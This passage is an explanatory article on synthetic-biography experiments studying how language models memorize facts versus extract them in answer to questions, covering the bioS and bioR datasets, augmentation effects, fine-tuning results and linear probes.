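# Synthetic-biography experiments on how language models store and extract facts

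## What was known about facts in language models before 2023

Researchers use synthetic-biography experiments to study how language models store and retrieve facts. They invent people, assign each one details such as a birth date, birth city and employer, and train a model on short biographies that state these facts. They then ask the model questions about the people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) introduced the method in *Physics of Language Models*, using 100,000 invented people. They found that a model could reproduce a biography word for word and still fail to answer a simple question about its subject.

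Why anyone would bother with invented people takes some explaining. By 2023 researchers had spent four years testing models on real ones.

### How a language model works

Take the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville". A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words: "born" is a single token in most systems, while a rare name like "Hodgenville" takes several. In next-token prediction, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these single steps:

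p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1})

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters over a large body of text to raise the probability p that the model gives the correct next token. The prediction error, or loss, on one token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. A model that has learned the Lincoln sentence has a loss near zero on "Hodgenville" given the five words before it.

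Almost all the models in this field are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers (12 in small GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model). At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, which is 768 numbers long in small GPT-2. Each layer changes the hidden states in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions. At the word "in", for example, it takes a weighted average of information from the earlier tokens, and training can give "Lincoln" a large weight. The feed-forward layer then transforms each position's hidden state separately, and works somewhat like a lookup table for facts. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

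Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific set of texts, such as questions and answers about American presidents. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains only a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable parameters, compared with 589,824 in the matrix itself, so LoRA disturbs less of what the model learned earlier.

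A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the hidden states of a frozen model. If a probe trained on other names can predict "Hodgenville" from the hidden state at "Lincoln", before the text mentions birth, then the model has already linked the birthplace to the name.

### Fill-in tests

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced the first widely used test of facts in language models. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and turned it into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly. Their test set, LAMA, had one handwritten sentence pattern per relation and allowed only single-token answers, chosen from about 21,000 candidates. The strongest model they tried was the large version of BERT, a Google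 model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

BERT-large named the right birthplace for 16.1% of 2,937 people. On a broader set of about 34,000 facts in 41 relations, its first choice was right 32.3% of the time. A conventional program for extracting facts from text, which was given the sentences that stated them, scored 13.8% on the birthplaces and 33.8% on the broader set. Always guessing the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0% on the broader set, so a system with no information about individuals could have achieved a good part of BERT's 32.3%.

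A fill-in score is only a lower bound on what a model knows, as Petroni and colleagues had acknowledged about their own test. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a model may have learned a fact from a sentence worded quite differently from the tester's. BERT's first choice for "DirectX is developed by ___" was Intel, but it correctly chose Microsoft when "developed" was changed to "created". Jiang and colleagues collected alternative patterns from Wikipedia and from automatic paraphrasing. Combining the predictions from several patterns raised the smaller BERT model's score from 31.1% to 39.6%.

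There were also reasons to think these scores were too high. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT for the native languages of French-speaking actors. It answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, who has an Italian-sounding name. BERT was guessing from names, which scores fairly well because people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian. The researchers then deleted questions whose answer appeared in the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch, and those where BERT associated a person's first or last name with the answer. The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

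Deleting the questions only lowered the score of a variant of BERT from 29.1% to 28.2% when it received a vector for the person or thing in place of the written name, so the deleted questions were probably not just the easy ones. Petroni and colleagues had seen a sign of the same problem in their own data. BERT did better on answers that occurred often in its training text, but it did not do better on subjects that were mentioned often.

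### Question tests

A more natural test is to ask the model a question. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) did this in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* with T5, a Google model pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text. For example, it might have to complete "President Franklin ___ born ___ January 1882". They then fine-tuned T5 on questions and answers and tested it on new questions, such as when Franklin D. Roosevelt was born, with no documents to consult. They compared this to a closed-book exam.

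Scores rose steadily with model size. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, T5 scored 29.1% with 220 million parameters and 50.1% with 11 billion, rising to 60.5% after extra pretraining on filling in missing names and dates. The automatic marking was also too strict. When the researchers read 150 rejected answers from another set, Natural Questions, they judged only 62% to be truly wrong. Large question sets like these became standard tests. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of the field, lists 96,000 items for TriviaQA and 322,000 for Natural Questions.

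T5 may have drawn some of its answers from fine-tuning. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) compared the test questions in three popular datasets with the questions that models had seen in fine-tuning. Between 58% and 72% of the test answers were also training answers, and 28% to 34% of the test questions had a paraphrase among the training questions. The paraphrases usually differed by only a word or two, as with "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

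On Natural Questions, the largest T5 model correctly answered 77.2% of the test questions that had a paraphrase in the training data, 22.2% of those where only the answer appeared there, and 9.4% of those where neither did. BART, a smaller model from Facebook, scored 67.6%, 10.2% and 0.8% on the same three groups. A simple program that found the most similar training question and returned its answer did slightly better than BART overall.

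Memory explains only part of this drop, because answers that never occur in training also tend to be obscure. Even the best system with access to Wikipedia fell from 71.3% to 34.5% between the first group and the last, but T5's accuracy fell by a factor of eight and BART's by a factor of more than eighty.

### Why filtering does not help

Lewis and colleagues looked for repeats between two lists of questions, which is easier than looking for them in pretraining text. That text comes largely from the internet, where people often ask and answer factual questions. If a model trained on it names Lincoln's birthplace, it may have drawn the fact from a biography, or it may equally be repeating an answer that appeared in its training text next to the question "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" The model gets the same score in both cases, and this is called the contamination problem.

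Allen-Zhu and Li explain why deleting the question from the training text and retraining fails. The text may also contain a question about where Lincoln grew up, the same question in French, or a garbled one such as "Where Abraham Lincoln birth in?", and a filter would have to catch them all. Lewis and colleagues had already found that automatic search missed paraphrases and flagged false ones in a far smaller job. They resorted to three expert readers, who checked samples of 1,000 test questions per set against up to 50 candidates each, but people cannot check billions of words of web text this way. Some pairs also took thought to match. For example, one question was about which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived on, and its partner was about an English island with a monastery that shares its name with a 1970s folk-rock band.

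A more fundamental problem is that a filter strict enough to remove everything that reveals Lincoln's birthplace would also remove the biography that states it, leaving nothing to test.

### Memorized and extractable

The biography experiments depend on distinguishing memorized facts from extractable ones, which most of these earlier tests could not do. A fact is memorized if the model predicts it correctly when shown the training text that precedes it. For example, the model continues "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with "Hodgenville". A fact is extractable if the model can give it in answer to a question after being fine-tuned on similar questions about other people. For example, a researcher fine-tunes the model on questions about Washington and Jefferson, then asks in which city Lincoln was born. The fine-tuning data leaves out the Lincoln question because training on it would teach the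 model the answer.

Memorizing a text does not guarantee that a language model can answer questions about the facts in it, though it more or less does for a human reader. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish memorization, which is remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France", from knowledge, which is the same information detached from any particular wording.

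Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) made an early attempt to measure the storage and extraction of facts separately in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*. They trained BART further on Wikipedia passages and checked whether it could restore key facts that had been blanked out. They then fine-tuned it on questions about some of the passages and tested it on questions about the rest. Human judges marked the answers.

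| Passages | Facts restored in the text | Questions answered without reading the passages | Questions answered after reading them | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 10 |
| 160 | 72.6% | 4.3% | 6.5% | 93 |
| 547 | 66.3% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 306 |

The first row is based on ten questions, so it deserves little weight. In the other two rows, BART could restore about 70% of the facts in the original passages, but training on those passages raised its accuracy on the questions by only about two percentage points. For example, after training on a passage saying that Southern California is "often abbreviated SoCal", it answered the question about the abbreviation with "Southern California".

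Wang and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning on questions had made BART forget facts it had memorized. Afterwards it could restore only 10.9% of those in the 160-passage set. Marking passages and questions with different labels raised that figure to 51.4%, but the share of questions answered rose only to 10.8%, so forgetting explains part of the gap but apparently not all of it. Training BART to write out the relevant passage before the answer helped more, raising the share of questions answered to 20.4%. Another limitation is that the passages were real Wikipedia text, and BART had been exposed to some of their content before the experiment began.

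In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) trained BERT from scratch only on invented triples, made of artificial symbols for entities and relations, so they knew every fact the model had seen and how often. In one experiment, they trained a very small BERT on 800,000 facts, showing it some once and others up to 100 times. It learned the frequent facts but not the rare ones.

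Full control over the training data also let researchers detect when a model gave correct answers for the wrong reason. In a test of symmetric relations (if A is married to B, then B is married to A), BERT completed 98.4% of the unseen reversals correctly, but it reversed every relation, including those that the researchers had filled with random pairs. Their test of memory reused the training statements with the last item blanked out, so it measured whether the model had memorized a fact, but not whether it could answer a question in another form.

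Using invented people lets experimenters both control the training data and ask about a fact in a new form. No web page mentions Anya Briar Forger, one of the people in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, so the training text cannot contain an unplanned question about her. The experimenters chose her birth city at random, so her name gives no clue to it. If a model trained on her biography, but only on questions about other people, answers that she was born in Princeton, New Jersey, it either took the fact from the biography or guessed correctly. The experimenters can calculate how often a guess would be correct.

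## The 2023 biographies and the question test

Allen-Zhu and Li made two sets of biographies of the same 100,000 invented people. They made the first set, bioS, by filling in sentence templates, and they had Llama, a language model from Meta, write the second, bioR. The questions are the same for both sets.

### The people

The researchers drew each person's first, middle and last names at random from lists of 400, 400 and 1,000 English names. The lists allow 160 million combinations, but 100,000 random draws would still produce about 30 pairs of people with the same full name, so the researchers redrew any duplicates. A model needs the full name to identify the person a text is about, because about 250 people share each first name and more than a fifth of the population share both their first and last names with someone else.

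Every person has six attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values | Information | Sentence templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 (200 years × 12 months × 28 days) | 16.04 bits | 46 |
| Birth city | 200 US cities | 7.64 bits | 49 |
| University | 300 US institutions | 8.23 bits | 49 |
| Major | 100 subjects | 6.64 bits | 52 |
| Employer | 263 companies | 8.04 bits | 47 |
| Work city | Location of the employer's headquarters | 0 bits | 48 |

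The researchers drew everything except the work city independently, with each value equally likely. The work city depends on the employer, so everyone at Meta Platforms works in Menlo Park, California.

Because the attributes are drawn independently, some biographies are implausible. In one, Carlos Jameson Stokes was born in November 2088 and has worked for United Airlines. The researchers kept these biographies because their models start from random parameters and have no outside knowledge for a biography to contradict.

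Independence also stops a model from working out one fact from another, so a correct answer must come from recall rather than reasoning. Zucchet and colleagues adapted the dataset partly for this reason. In the original dataset, five attributes cannot be derived from the others, but a model could work out the work city by remembering the employer and where that company is based.

A value drawn from n equally likely possibilities carries log₂ n bits of information. The five independent attributes of one person therefore carry

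log₂(67,200) + log₂(200) + log₂(300) + log₂(100) + log₂(263) ≈ 46.6 bits,

or about as much as the results of 47 coin tosses. In a 2024 follow-up on storage capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li put the figure at 47.6 bits, because they also counted a pronoun with two possible values.

### Text from templates

For bioS, the researchers prepared about 50 sentence templates per attribute, 291 in all. For each person, they picked one template per attribute at random and filled in the details. Anya Briar Forger's entry begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Five more sentences, all starting with "She", cover her early years in Princeton, New Jersey, her teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, her focus on Communications, her role at Meta Platforms and her employment in Menlo Park. The full name appears only in the first sentence, and the researchers assigned each person "he",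 "she" or "they" at random. Entries average 73 tokens.

Many of the templates are loose paraphrases. For example, Aidan Alexa Dennis "had employment prospects at" Johnson & Johnson. A model has to learn that this phrase is used here to mean "had a job at", and that both phrases answer a question about which company someone worked for.

In the basic version, bioS single, the researchers generated one entry per person and repeated it unchanged throughout training. The templates allow nearly 13 billion combinations, so the wording varies widely between people. To reproduce an entry word for word, a model has to store the facts and about 34 more bits per person to identify the templates used.

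*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) lists five sentence templates for each of the five independent attributes, which anyone rebuilding the dataset can use. Its name and value lists are the same sizes as the original's. It describes the birth years as 100 years from 1900 to 2099, apparently an error for 200.

### Text from Llama

For bioR, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama a person's name and six facts, and asked it in varied wording to write a 50-word biography. If a biography lacked any of the six facts, they sampled again until all six appeared. The entries average 72.3 tokens, almost the same as in bioS. Most begin with the person's full name, and the order of the facts varies.

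Llama also added details. The prompt for Nicole Kevin Pratt contained nothing about her family or job title, but in her entry she is a vice president with a husband and three children. Resampling ensured that every value appeared somewhere in the text, but not that it kept its intended meaning. For example, Pratt worked in Cincinnati according to her prompt, but in her entry she lives there.

### Three ways to vary the text

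The main thing the researchers varied between experiments was how many different ways the training text stated each person's facts. They call this augmentation, and it took three forms:

- **multiM** gives each person M entries with the same facts in different words. For bioS, the researchers drew new templates for every entry, so in another version Forger "came into this world" on her birth date and "originated from" Princeton. For bioR, Llama wrote the biography again. The bioS experiments used M = 2 and M = 5.
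- **permute** shuffles the six sentences of a bioS entry. With multiM, each of the M entries gets its own random order. Without it, a number gives the count of shuffles, so permute5 produces five entries containing the same six sentences in different orders. The researchers did not shuffle bioR, where the order already varied.
- **fullname** replaces every pronoun with the person's full name. In bioR it also replaces partial names, such as a first name used alone.

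A shuffled entry still has the full name only in its first sentence, unless the researchers also applied fullname. With permute1, each person still has one unchanging entry, but the sentence order differs from person to person. In bioS single, the birth date always comes first and the work city last.

Combining these changes gave 15 augmented versions of bioS besides the basic one. For example, bioS multi5+permute has five entries per person, each with newly drawn templates and its own sentence order.

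### Models and pretraining

The models follow the design of GPT-2, with one main change to how they represent position. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the vector of the token there. Allen-Zhu and Li instead used rotary position embedding. This rotates each vector that attention compares by an angle that depends on its position, so the comparison reflects the distance between the two tokens.

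All three sizes have 12 layers. They differ in the length of the hidden state and the number of attention heads, which are copies of the attention step that run in parallel.

| Parameters | Heads | Hidden state | Trained on | Steps | Passes over the basic dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12 | 768 | bioS | 80,000 | 540 |
| 302 million | 20 | 1,280 | bioR | 150,000 | 1,000 |
| 682 million | 32 | 2,048 | bioS or bioR | 200,000 | 1,350 |

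The researchers trained the largest model only to check whether a failure seen in the smaller models would persist with more parameters and longer training. They also tried Llama's architecture at the two smaller sizes and got similar results.

Even the smallest model can easily store the data. The facts about all 100,000 people take about 4.7 million bits, the names 1.1 million, and the choice of templates in bioS single 3.4 million. In the 2024 follow-up, Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-2-style models could store about one bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact, and about two after 1,000. At the lower rate, a model with 124 million parameters could store more than 13 times as much as bioS single requires. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to explain a failure to answer questions about the people.

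For pretraining, the researchers sampled entries at random, joined them with a marker between people, and cut the result into 512-token sequences, using 96 per training step. They used AdamW, a standard algorithm for adjusting parameters, with a weight decay of 0.1. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose to 0.001 over the first 1,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to 0.0001. By the end, the models predicted the tokens of the six attributes with well over 99% accuracy.

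### Passes and exposures

The figure of 540 passes follows from the training budget. The 124-million-parameter model processes

80,000 steps × 96 sequences × 512 tokens ≈ 3.93 billion tokens,

while one pass over bioS single takes only

100,000 entries × 73 tokens = 7.3 million tokens.

Dividing the first number by the second gives about 540 passes. Each person has one entry, so the model trains on each person's facts about 540 times, always in the same words.

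With five entries per person, one pass through the data takes 36.5 million tokens. The researchers kept the number of training steps the same, so the model trains on each entry only about 108 times. It still trains on each person's facts about 5 × 108 = 540 times, but now in five different texts.

| Version of bioS | Entries per person | Wording | Sentence order | Passes over each entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
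| single | 1 | One set of templates | Same for everyone | 540 |
| single+permute5 | 5 | One set, reused | Five shuffles | 108 |
| multi2 | 2 | New set per entry | Same for everyone | 270 |
| multi5 | 5 | New set per entry | Same for everyone | 108 |
| multi5+permute | 5 | New set per entry | New shuffle per entry | 108 |

Varied biographies replace repeated copies of the same biography, so total exposure to the facts stays the same. Allen-Zhu and Li report 96.6% accuracy on held-out people for multi5+permute and 9.7% for bioS single, and this difference cannot come from showing one model the facts more often.

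The fullname versions are a slight exception because replacing five pronouns with three-word names adds at least ten tokens to an entry, so the same budget allows at most about 470 passes. Any benefit from fullname comes despite somewhat fewer exposures to the facts, though each name appears far more often.

The two counts can differ much more than this. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that one pass over a large web collection might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times. In their 2024 experiments, they drew new templates and a new sentence order each time a person came up, so a model could be exposed to someone's facts 1,000 times and probably never see the same text twice.

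### The questions

There are six questions about each person, one for each attribute, and only the name changes from person to person. For example, the question about Forger's birthplace is "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" and the correct answer is "Princeton, NJ".

Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained the model on the biographies of all 100,000 people, whom they divided into two halves of 50,000. They then fine-tuned it on 300,000 question-answer pairs about one half and tested it on the 300,000 questions about the other. The model had trained on the biographies of these held-out people but never on a question about them.

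The researchers fine-tuned for 50,000 steps with batches of 48, either adjusting all the parameters or using LoRA. In most experiments, they applied LoRA corrections of rank 8 or 16 to two of the matrices in each attention layer, and a rank-128 correction to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. In the smallest model, the rank-8 version has about 0.3 million trainable parameters in attention and 6.5 million in the embedding layer. The large embedding correction helped the model adapt to questions, which look quite different from biographies.

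The researchers reported the better of the two LoRA runs. When adjusting all the parameters, they tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay and reported the best test score. Because they wanted to know whether any setting would work at all, reporting the best score makes a failure more convincing, although it would normally make a method look better than it is.

In an alternative called mixed training, the model trains on everyone's biographies and half the people's questions together from the start. In most of these runs, questions and answers made up 80% of the training tokens. The number of steps stayed the same, so a model trained on bioS single made only about 108 passes over the biographies. The test again used only questions about the other half of the people.

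### Scoring and guessing

An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly. This rule suits bioS, where the biographies and the answers use the same form of each value, but it is harsher on bioR. Llama's entry for Forger gives the university as "MIT" and the birth date as "2nd October 1996", but the expected answers are "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and "October 2, 1996". A model could learn both facts from that entry and still be marked wrong if it copied Llama's wording.

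Exact matching makes lucky guesses rare. The researchers compared their results with a majority-guess baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer to each question. This baseline is about 0.5% for birth city, 0.3% for university, 1% for major, 0.4% for employer, and close to zero for full birth date.

The exception is the work city. 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York, so always answering "New York, NY" would score about that much on this question. The baseline averaged over all six questions is about 2.7%, and most of that comes from the work city question.

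## Memorized but not extractable

After pretraining on bioS single, the 124-million-parameter model had memorized the biographies, predicting more than 99% of the attribute tokens correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on the questions about half of the people, and it learned nearly all of those answers. On the questions about the other half, its accuracy averaged 9.7%.

That is better than the 2.7% it would get by always giving the most common answer, but the model could recite the text containing the correct answer to almost every question it got wrong.

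The near-perfect score on the training half is weak evidence that the model learned to extract facts from the biographies. Fine-tuning used up to 2.4 million examples, enough for the model to train on each question-answer pair about eight times, so it could have memorized the answers one by one. If it had instead learned to take its answers from the biographies, it would also have been able to answer questions about the held-out people, whose biographies it knew equally well.

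### Larger models and other settings

The model was not simply too small or undertrained. The 682-million-parameter version, after about 1,350 passes over the biographies, failed in the same way.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried both full fine-tuning and LoRA, with ranks from 2 to 32 in the attention layers and from 0 (no correction) to 128 in the embedding layer. A high rank in the attention layers was unnecessary, and no combination made the model good at answering questions about held-out people.

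The failure also occurred with Llama's architecture and with biographies written by Llama. On bioR single, the average for people with one entry each was 10.0%. This was almost the same as on bioS single, even though the text was more natural and the model was more than twice as large.

The researchers also tested whether models trained only on biographies struggle to answer questions because they know too little English to understand them. They took half of the pretraining text from a 16-gigabyte collection of Wikipedia articles and books, and the other half from bioR single. The model's English improved, but it still struggled to answer questions about the people.

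### Where the 9.7% comes from

Accuracy varied widely between the six attributes. The table compares bioS single with single+permute1, where the sentence order differs from person to person.

| Attribute | Always giving the most common answer | bioS single | bioS single+permute1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | Near 0% | 33% | About 2% or less |
| Birth city | 0.5% | About 4% | About 2% or less |
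| University | 0.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Major | 1.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Employer | 0.4% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Work city | 13.7% | 13.8% | 13.7% |
| **Average** | **2.7%** | **9.7%** | **4.4%** |

The figures for the last four attributes come from Allen-Zhu and Li's companion paper on what else models can do with stored facts. The approximate figures are calculated from the averages. For bioS single, for example, the six accuracies must add up to 6 × 9.7 = 58.2, which leaves about 4 for birth city.

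Birth date contributes 33 / 6 = 5.5 of the 9.7 points. Work city contributes another 2.3, but always answering "New York, NY" would score almost the same. The other four attributes together add only 1.9. The model therefore did little better than guessing on everything except birth dates.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the exception to the birth date's position. In bioS single, the birth date always comes right after the name, so the model has no other facts about the person to predict it from.

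By the later sentences of a biography, the model has seen enough details to identify the person without using the name. There are 67,200 × 200 ≈ 13.4 million combinations of birth date and birth city, so fewer than 1% of the 100,000 people share both with anyone else. The model can therefore learn that whoever was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton studied at MIT, without connecting MIT to the name Anya Briar Forger. This is enough to recite her biography, but it doesn't help the model answer a question that gives only her name. The researchers' probes of the model's hidden states support this account.

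Placing an attribute right after the name is not enough to make it extractable, since the model still got two thirds of the birth dates wrong. The single+permute1 version shows this more clearly. Each attribute comes first for about a sixth of the people, so if the model could extract a third of whatever came first, it would score at least 5.5% on every attribute. Instead, accuracy on birth dates fell sharply, and university, major and employer gained at most 2.4 points.

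Allen-Zhu and Li note this as an exception to their general finding that augmentation helps. A likely reason is that the model still sees only one text per person, but the position of a given fact now varies between people. A method of finding birth dates that works for one person may therefore fail for another.

### What each change to the text did

Giving each person several different texts had a much larger effect, at the same total exposure to the facts:

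| Version of bioS | Text for each person | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| single+permute1 | One entry, in an order that varies between people | 4.4% |
| single | One entry, in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| multi5 | Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| single+permute5 | One wording, in five orders | 70% |
| multi5+permute | Five wordings, each in its own order | 96.6% |

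The single+permute1 and single+permute5 models train on the same six sentences about each person, and only the number of different sentence orders changes. Accuracy rises from 4.4% with single+permute1 to 70% with single+permute5, so a model can learn to extract most of the facts without training on paraphrases of them.

Changing the wording without changing the order raised accuracy less. A French translation also raised it to about 40%, close to the result for five English wordings.

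The accuracies for employer and work city, which Allen-Zhu and Li give in the companion paper, help explain why order matters so much:

| Version of bioS | Employer | Work city |
|---|---|---|
| single | 1.1% | 13.8% |
| single+fullname | 50.5% | 14.1% |
| multi5 | 10.2% | 13.8% |
| multi5+fullname | 91.9% | 26.8% |
| multi5+permute | 95.1% | 98.7% |

When each biography appeared in five wordings with its facts in a fixed order, the model extracted only 10.2% of employers, and its accuracy on work cities was no better than guessing. Since its average across all attributes was 41%, it must have averaged about 55% on the other four, which all come earlier in the text. The employer sentence always follows the same four facts, so the model can still predict the employer from them, however the sentences are worded.

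Even with one entry per person, repeating the full name in every sentence raised accuracy from 2.3% to 63.0% for universities, from 4.0% to 55.7% for majors and from 1.1% to 50.5% for employers. With the name repeated, each of these attributes comes soon after it, as only the birth date did before.

Accuracy on work city barely improved, because the city depends entirely on the employer. In the fixed order, "Meta Platforms" always comes before "Menlo Park", so the model can learn to predict the city from the company without linking it to the person. With multi5+fullname, the model correctly named the employer for 91.9% of held-out people but the work city for only 26.8%. It had also learned where the companies were based, but it usually failed to combine that with the person's employer to give the city.

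Another test in the companion paper supports this reading. The researchers asked for the employer and the work city in the same question. After training on multi5+fullname, the model was almost always right when it had to name the company first, since it could then use that name to find the city. Accuracy dropped sharply when it had to name the city first. Shuffling the sentences removes the problem, because the work city then often comes before the employer and the model has to predict the city without the employer's name.

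On bioR, generating more biographies per person also raised accuracy.

Even with well-augmented biographies, a model cannot use what it has memorized for every task. It may give a complete birth date correctly and still fail when asked only for the year, which comes last in the date. Models also scored close to zero when given all six of a held-out person's attributes and asked for the first name, however much the researchers augmented the biographies. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the facts before the name.

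These results may explain why large commercial models can answer questions about well-known people. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the internet repeats facts in many wordings and orders, much as multi5+permute does. But web text also contains questions and answers, which can make facts extractable even without varied biographies.

### Questions during pretraining

Mixed training, which includes questions from the start, avoided most of the failure. With one unchanging entry per person, accuracy on held-out people was 86.6% for bioS and 77.7% for bioR, despite far fewer passes over the biographies. A model can therefore learn extractable facts about a person from a single fixed text. Strict marking cannot explain the 10.0% on bioR, since mixed training reached 77.7% under the same marking. Allen-Zhu and Li tracked accuracy on the biographies and the questions separately for the two halves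 of the population. The model appeared to learn the facts about the first half from the questions, then connect them to those people's biographies, and only then become able to answer questions about the second half, which the researchers compare to studying to pass a test. Raising the proportion of questions in training also improved accuracy on held-out people, especially when the biographies had little augmentation, which fits this explanation. Augmenting the biographies made little difference to mixed training.

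### Did fine-tuning overwrite the facts?

Wang and colleagues found in 2021 that fine-tuning BART on questions made it forget most of the facts it had memorized. Perhaps the same happened here, and the model could use its facts after pretraining but lost them while learning 300,000 answers.

Allen-Zhu and Li reject forgetting as the explanation because of their results with LoRA. LoRA should cause much less forgetting than fine-tuning all the weights, but it only slightly improved accuracy on held-out people.

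This evidence is good but not conclusive on its own. The original parameters are unchanged, but the model uses the corrections whenever it answers a question, and a rank-128 correction to the embedding layer can change the vectors for the tokens in people's names. A more direct test would be to give the fine-tuned model the biographies again and count how many attributes it could still predict.

The augmented versions provide a stronger argument that fine-tuning did not cause the failure on bioS single. The model pretrained on multi5+permute scored 96.6% after the same LoRA procedure, so fine-tuning on questions does not generally erase biographical facts. It could still have erased those in bioS single if facts learned from one fixed text were far more fragile, but the probing results count against this too, since the probed models had not yet trained on any questions.

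Fine-tuning could also teach a model not to use facts it still stores. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) proves that fine-tuning on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even if it has stored the right one. In experiments on standard question sets, models also answered less accurately after fine-tuning on poorly stored facts than after fine-tuning on well-known ones, although pretraining had covered both.

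Something like this may have happened with bioS single. The model could not easily retrieve the answers to its training questions, so it may have memorized them instead. It must have used the names to some extent, because it answered correctly for 50,000 people whose questions differed only in the name. But some of its answers for the held-out people could well have been generic, since its 13.8% accuracy on work cities is about what it would score by always answering "New York, NY". If so, the biographies still cause the problem by linking the facts poorly to the names, but the choice of fine-tuning data makes it worse.

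### "Regardless of subsequent instruction fine-tuning"

In the abstract of the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li write that without augmentation, facts may be memorized but not extractable, "leading to 0% accuracy, regardless of subsequent instruction fine ...". Instruction fine-tuning is training on requests paired with suitable responses, and the question fine-tuning in these experiments is a simple form of it.

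It is fair to say that accuracy on most attributes was close to guessing, but the figure of 0% is an exaggeration. The lowest average accuracies are 4.4% and 9.7%, and the model trained on bioS single got a third of the birth dates right.

The larger claim is that extraction fails "regardless" of fine-tuning. The experiments support this well for one kind of fine-tuning, in which the model trains on direct answers to six fixed questions about half of the people. The failure persisted when the researchers varied the model size, the length of pretraining, the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of model parameters they adjusted, but they always trained the model to go straight from a name to an answer.

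The same pretrained model might answer correctly if it were fine-tuned to recite a person's biography first and then copy the employer from that text. Because it has memorized Forger's entry word for word, it should be able to write the entry out from her name, including the sentence about Meta Platforms. A similar method had helped BART in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, though its score remained low.

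In the companion paper, the form of fine-tuning made a larger difference. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary number from 0 to 99, then asked for the remainder when the number for a person's major is divided by five. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, a model that had to answer immediately scored 31.6% on held-out people. A model that was trained to write out the major first, and did so in the test, scored 99.3%. Writing down an intermediate step can therefore fix a failure to answer directly. But both models started from the same model pretrained on multi5+permute, which could already name the majors, so the result does not show that writing out the major would help a model pretrained on bioS single.

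The main paper's practical advice is more cautious than its abstract. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important texts before pretraining, because leaving the problem until fine-tuning is "often too late". Their experiments support that advice for models that have to answer directly. Other researchers have since tested the separate question of whether any later training can make such facts extractable.

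## Where the attributes are stored

Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on the hidden states of their pretrained models to test whether a model trained on bioS single predicts a person's employer from the earlier facts in the biography rather than from the name. In P-probing, they gave the model a biography and checked how early in the text a probe could predict each attribute. In Q-probing, they gave it only the person's full name.

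### Reading attributes partway through a biography

P-probing uses six positions in each entry, each at the token just before an attribute first appears. In Forger's entry, the first is "on" in "was born on" and the fifth is "at" in "She had a professional role at". At each position, the probe has to predict every attribute that has not yet appeared. This makes up to 6 × 6 = 36 tasks across the whole dataset.

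The researchers froze the pretrained model and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden state. They also trained a rank-2 correction to the embedding layer, to help the model adjust to a new task. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,256 tokens, the correction has 2 × (50,256 + 768) = 102,048 parameters, less than a thousandth of the model's total. Doubling the rank made little difference. They trained these probes on half of the people and tested them on the other half, so a probe could not score well just by memorizing who worked where.

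Most of the published figures are for the first token of each value, which for a birth date is the month. Always guessing the most common first token would score 8.3% for birth month and 1.5% for employer, but 37.0% for university, presumably because many of the names begin with "University".

### Forger's employer

For bioS single, the employer only becomes readable at the last moment:

| What the text has given so far | Next attribute | Employer readable |
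|---|---|---|
| Name, birth date | Birth city | 1.2% |
| Name, birth date, birth city | University | 1.3% |
| Name, birth date, birth city, university | Major | 2.4% |
| Name, birth date, birth city, university, major | Employer | 99.5% |
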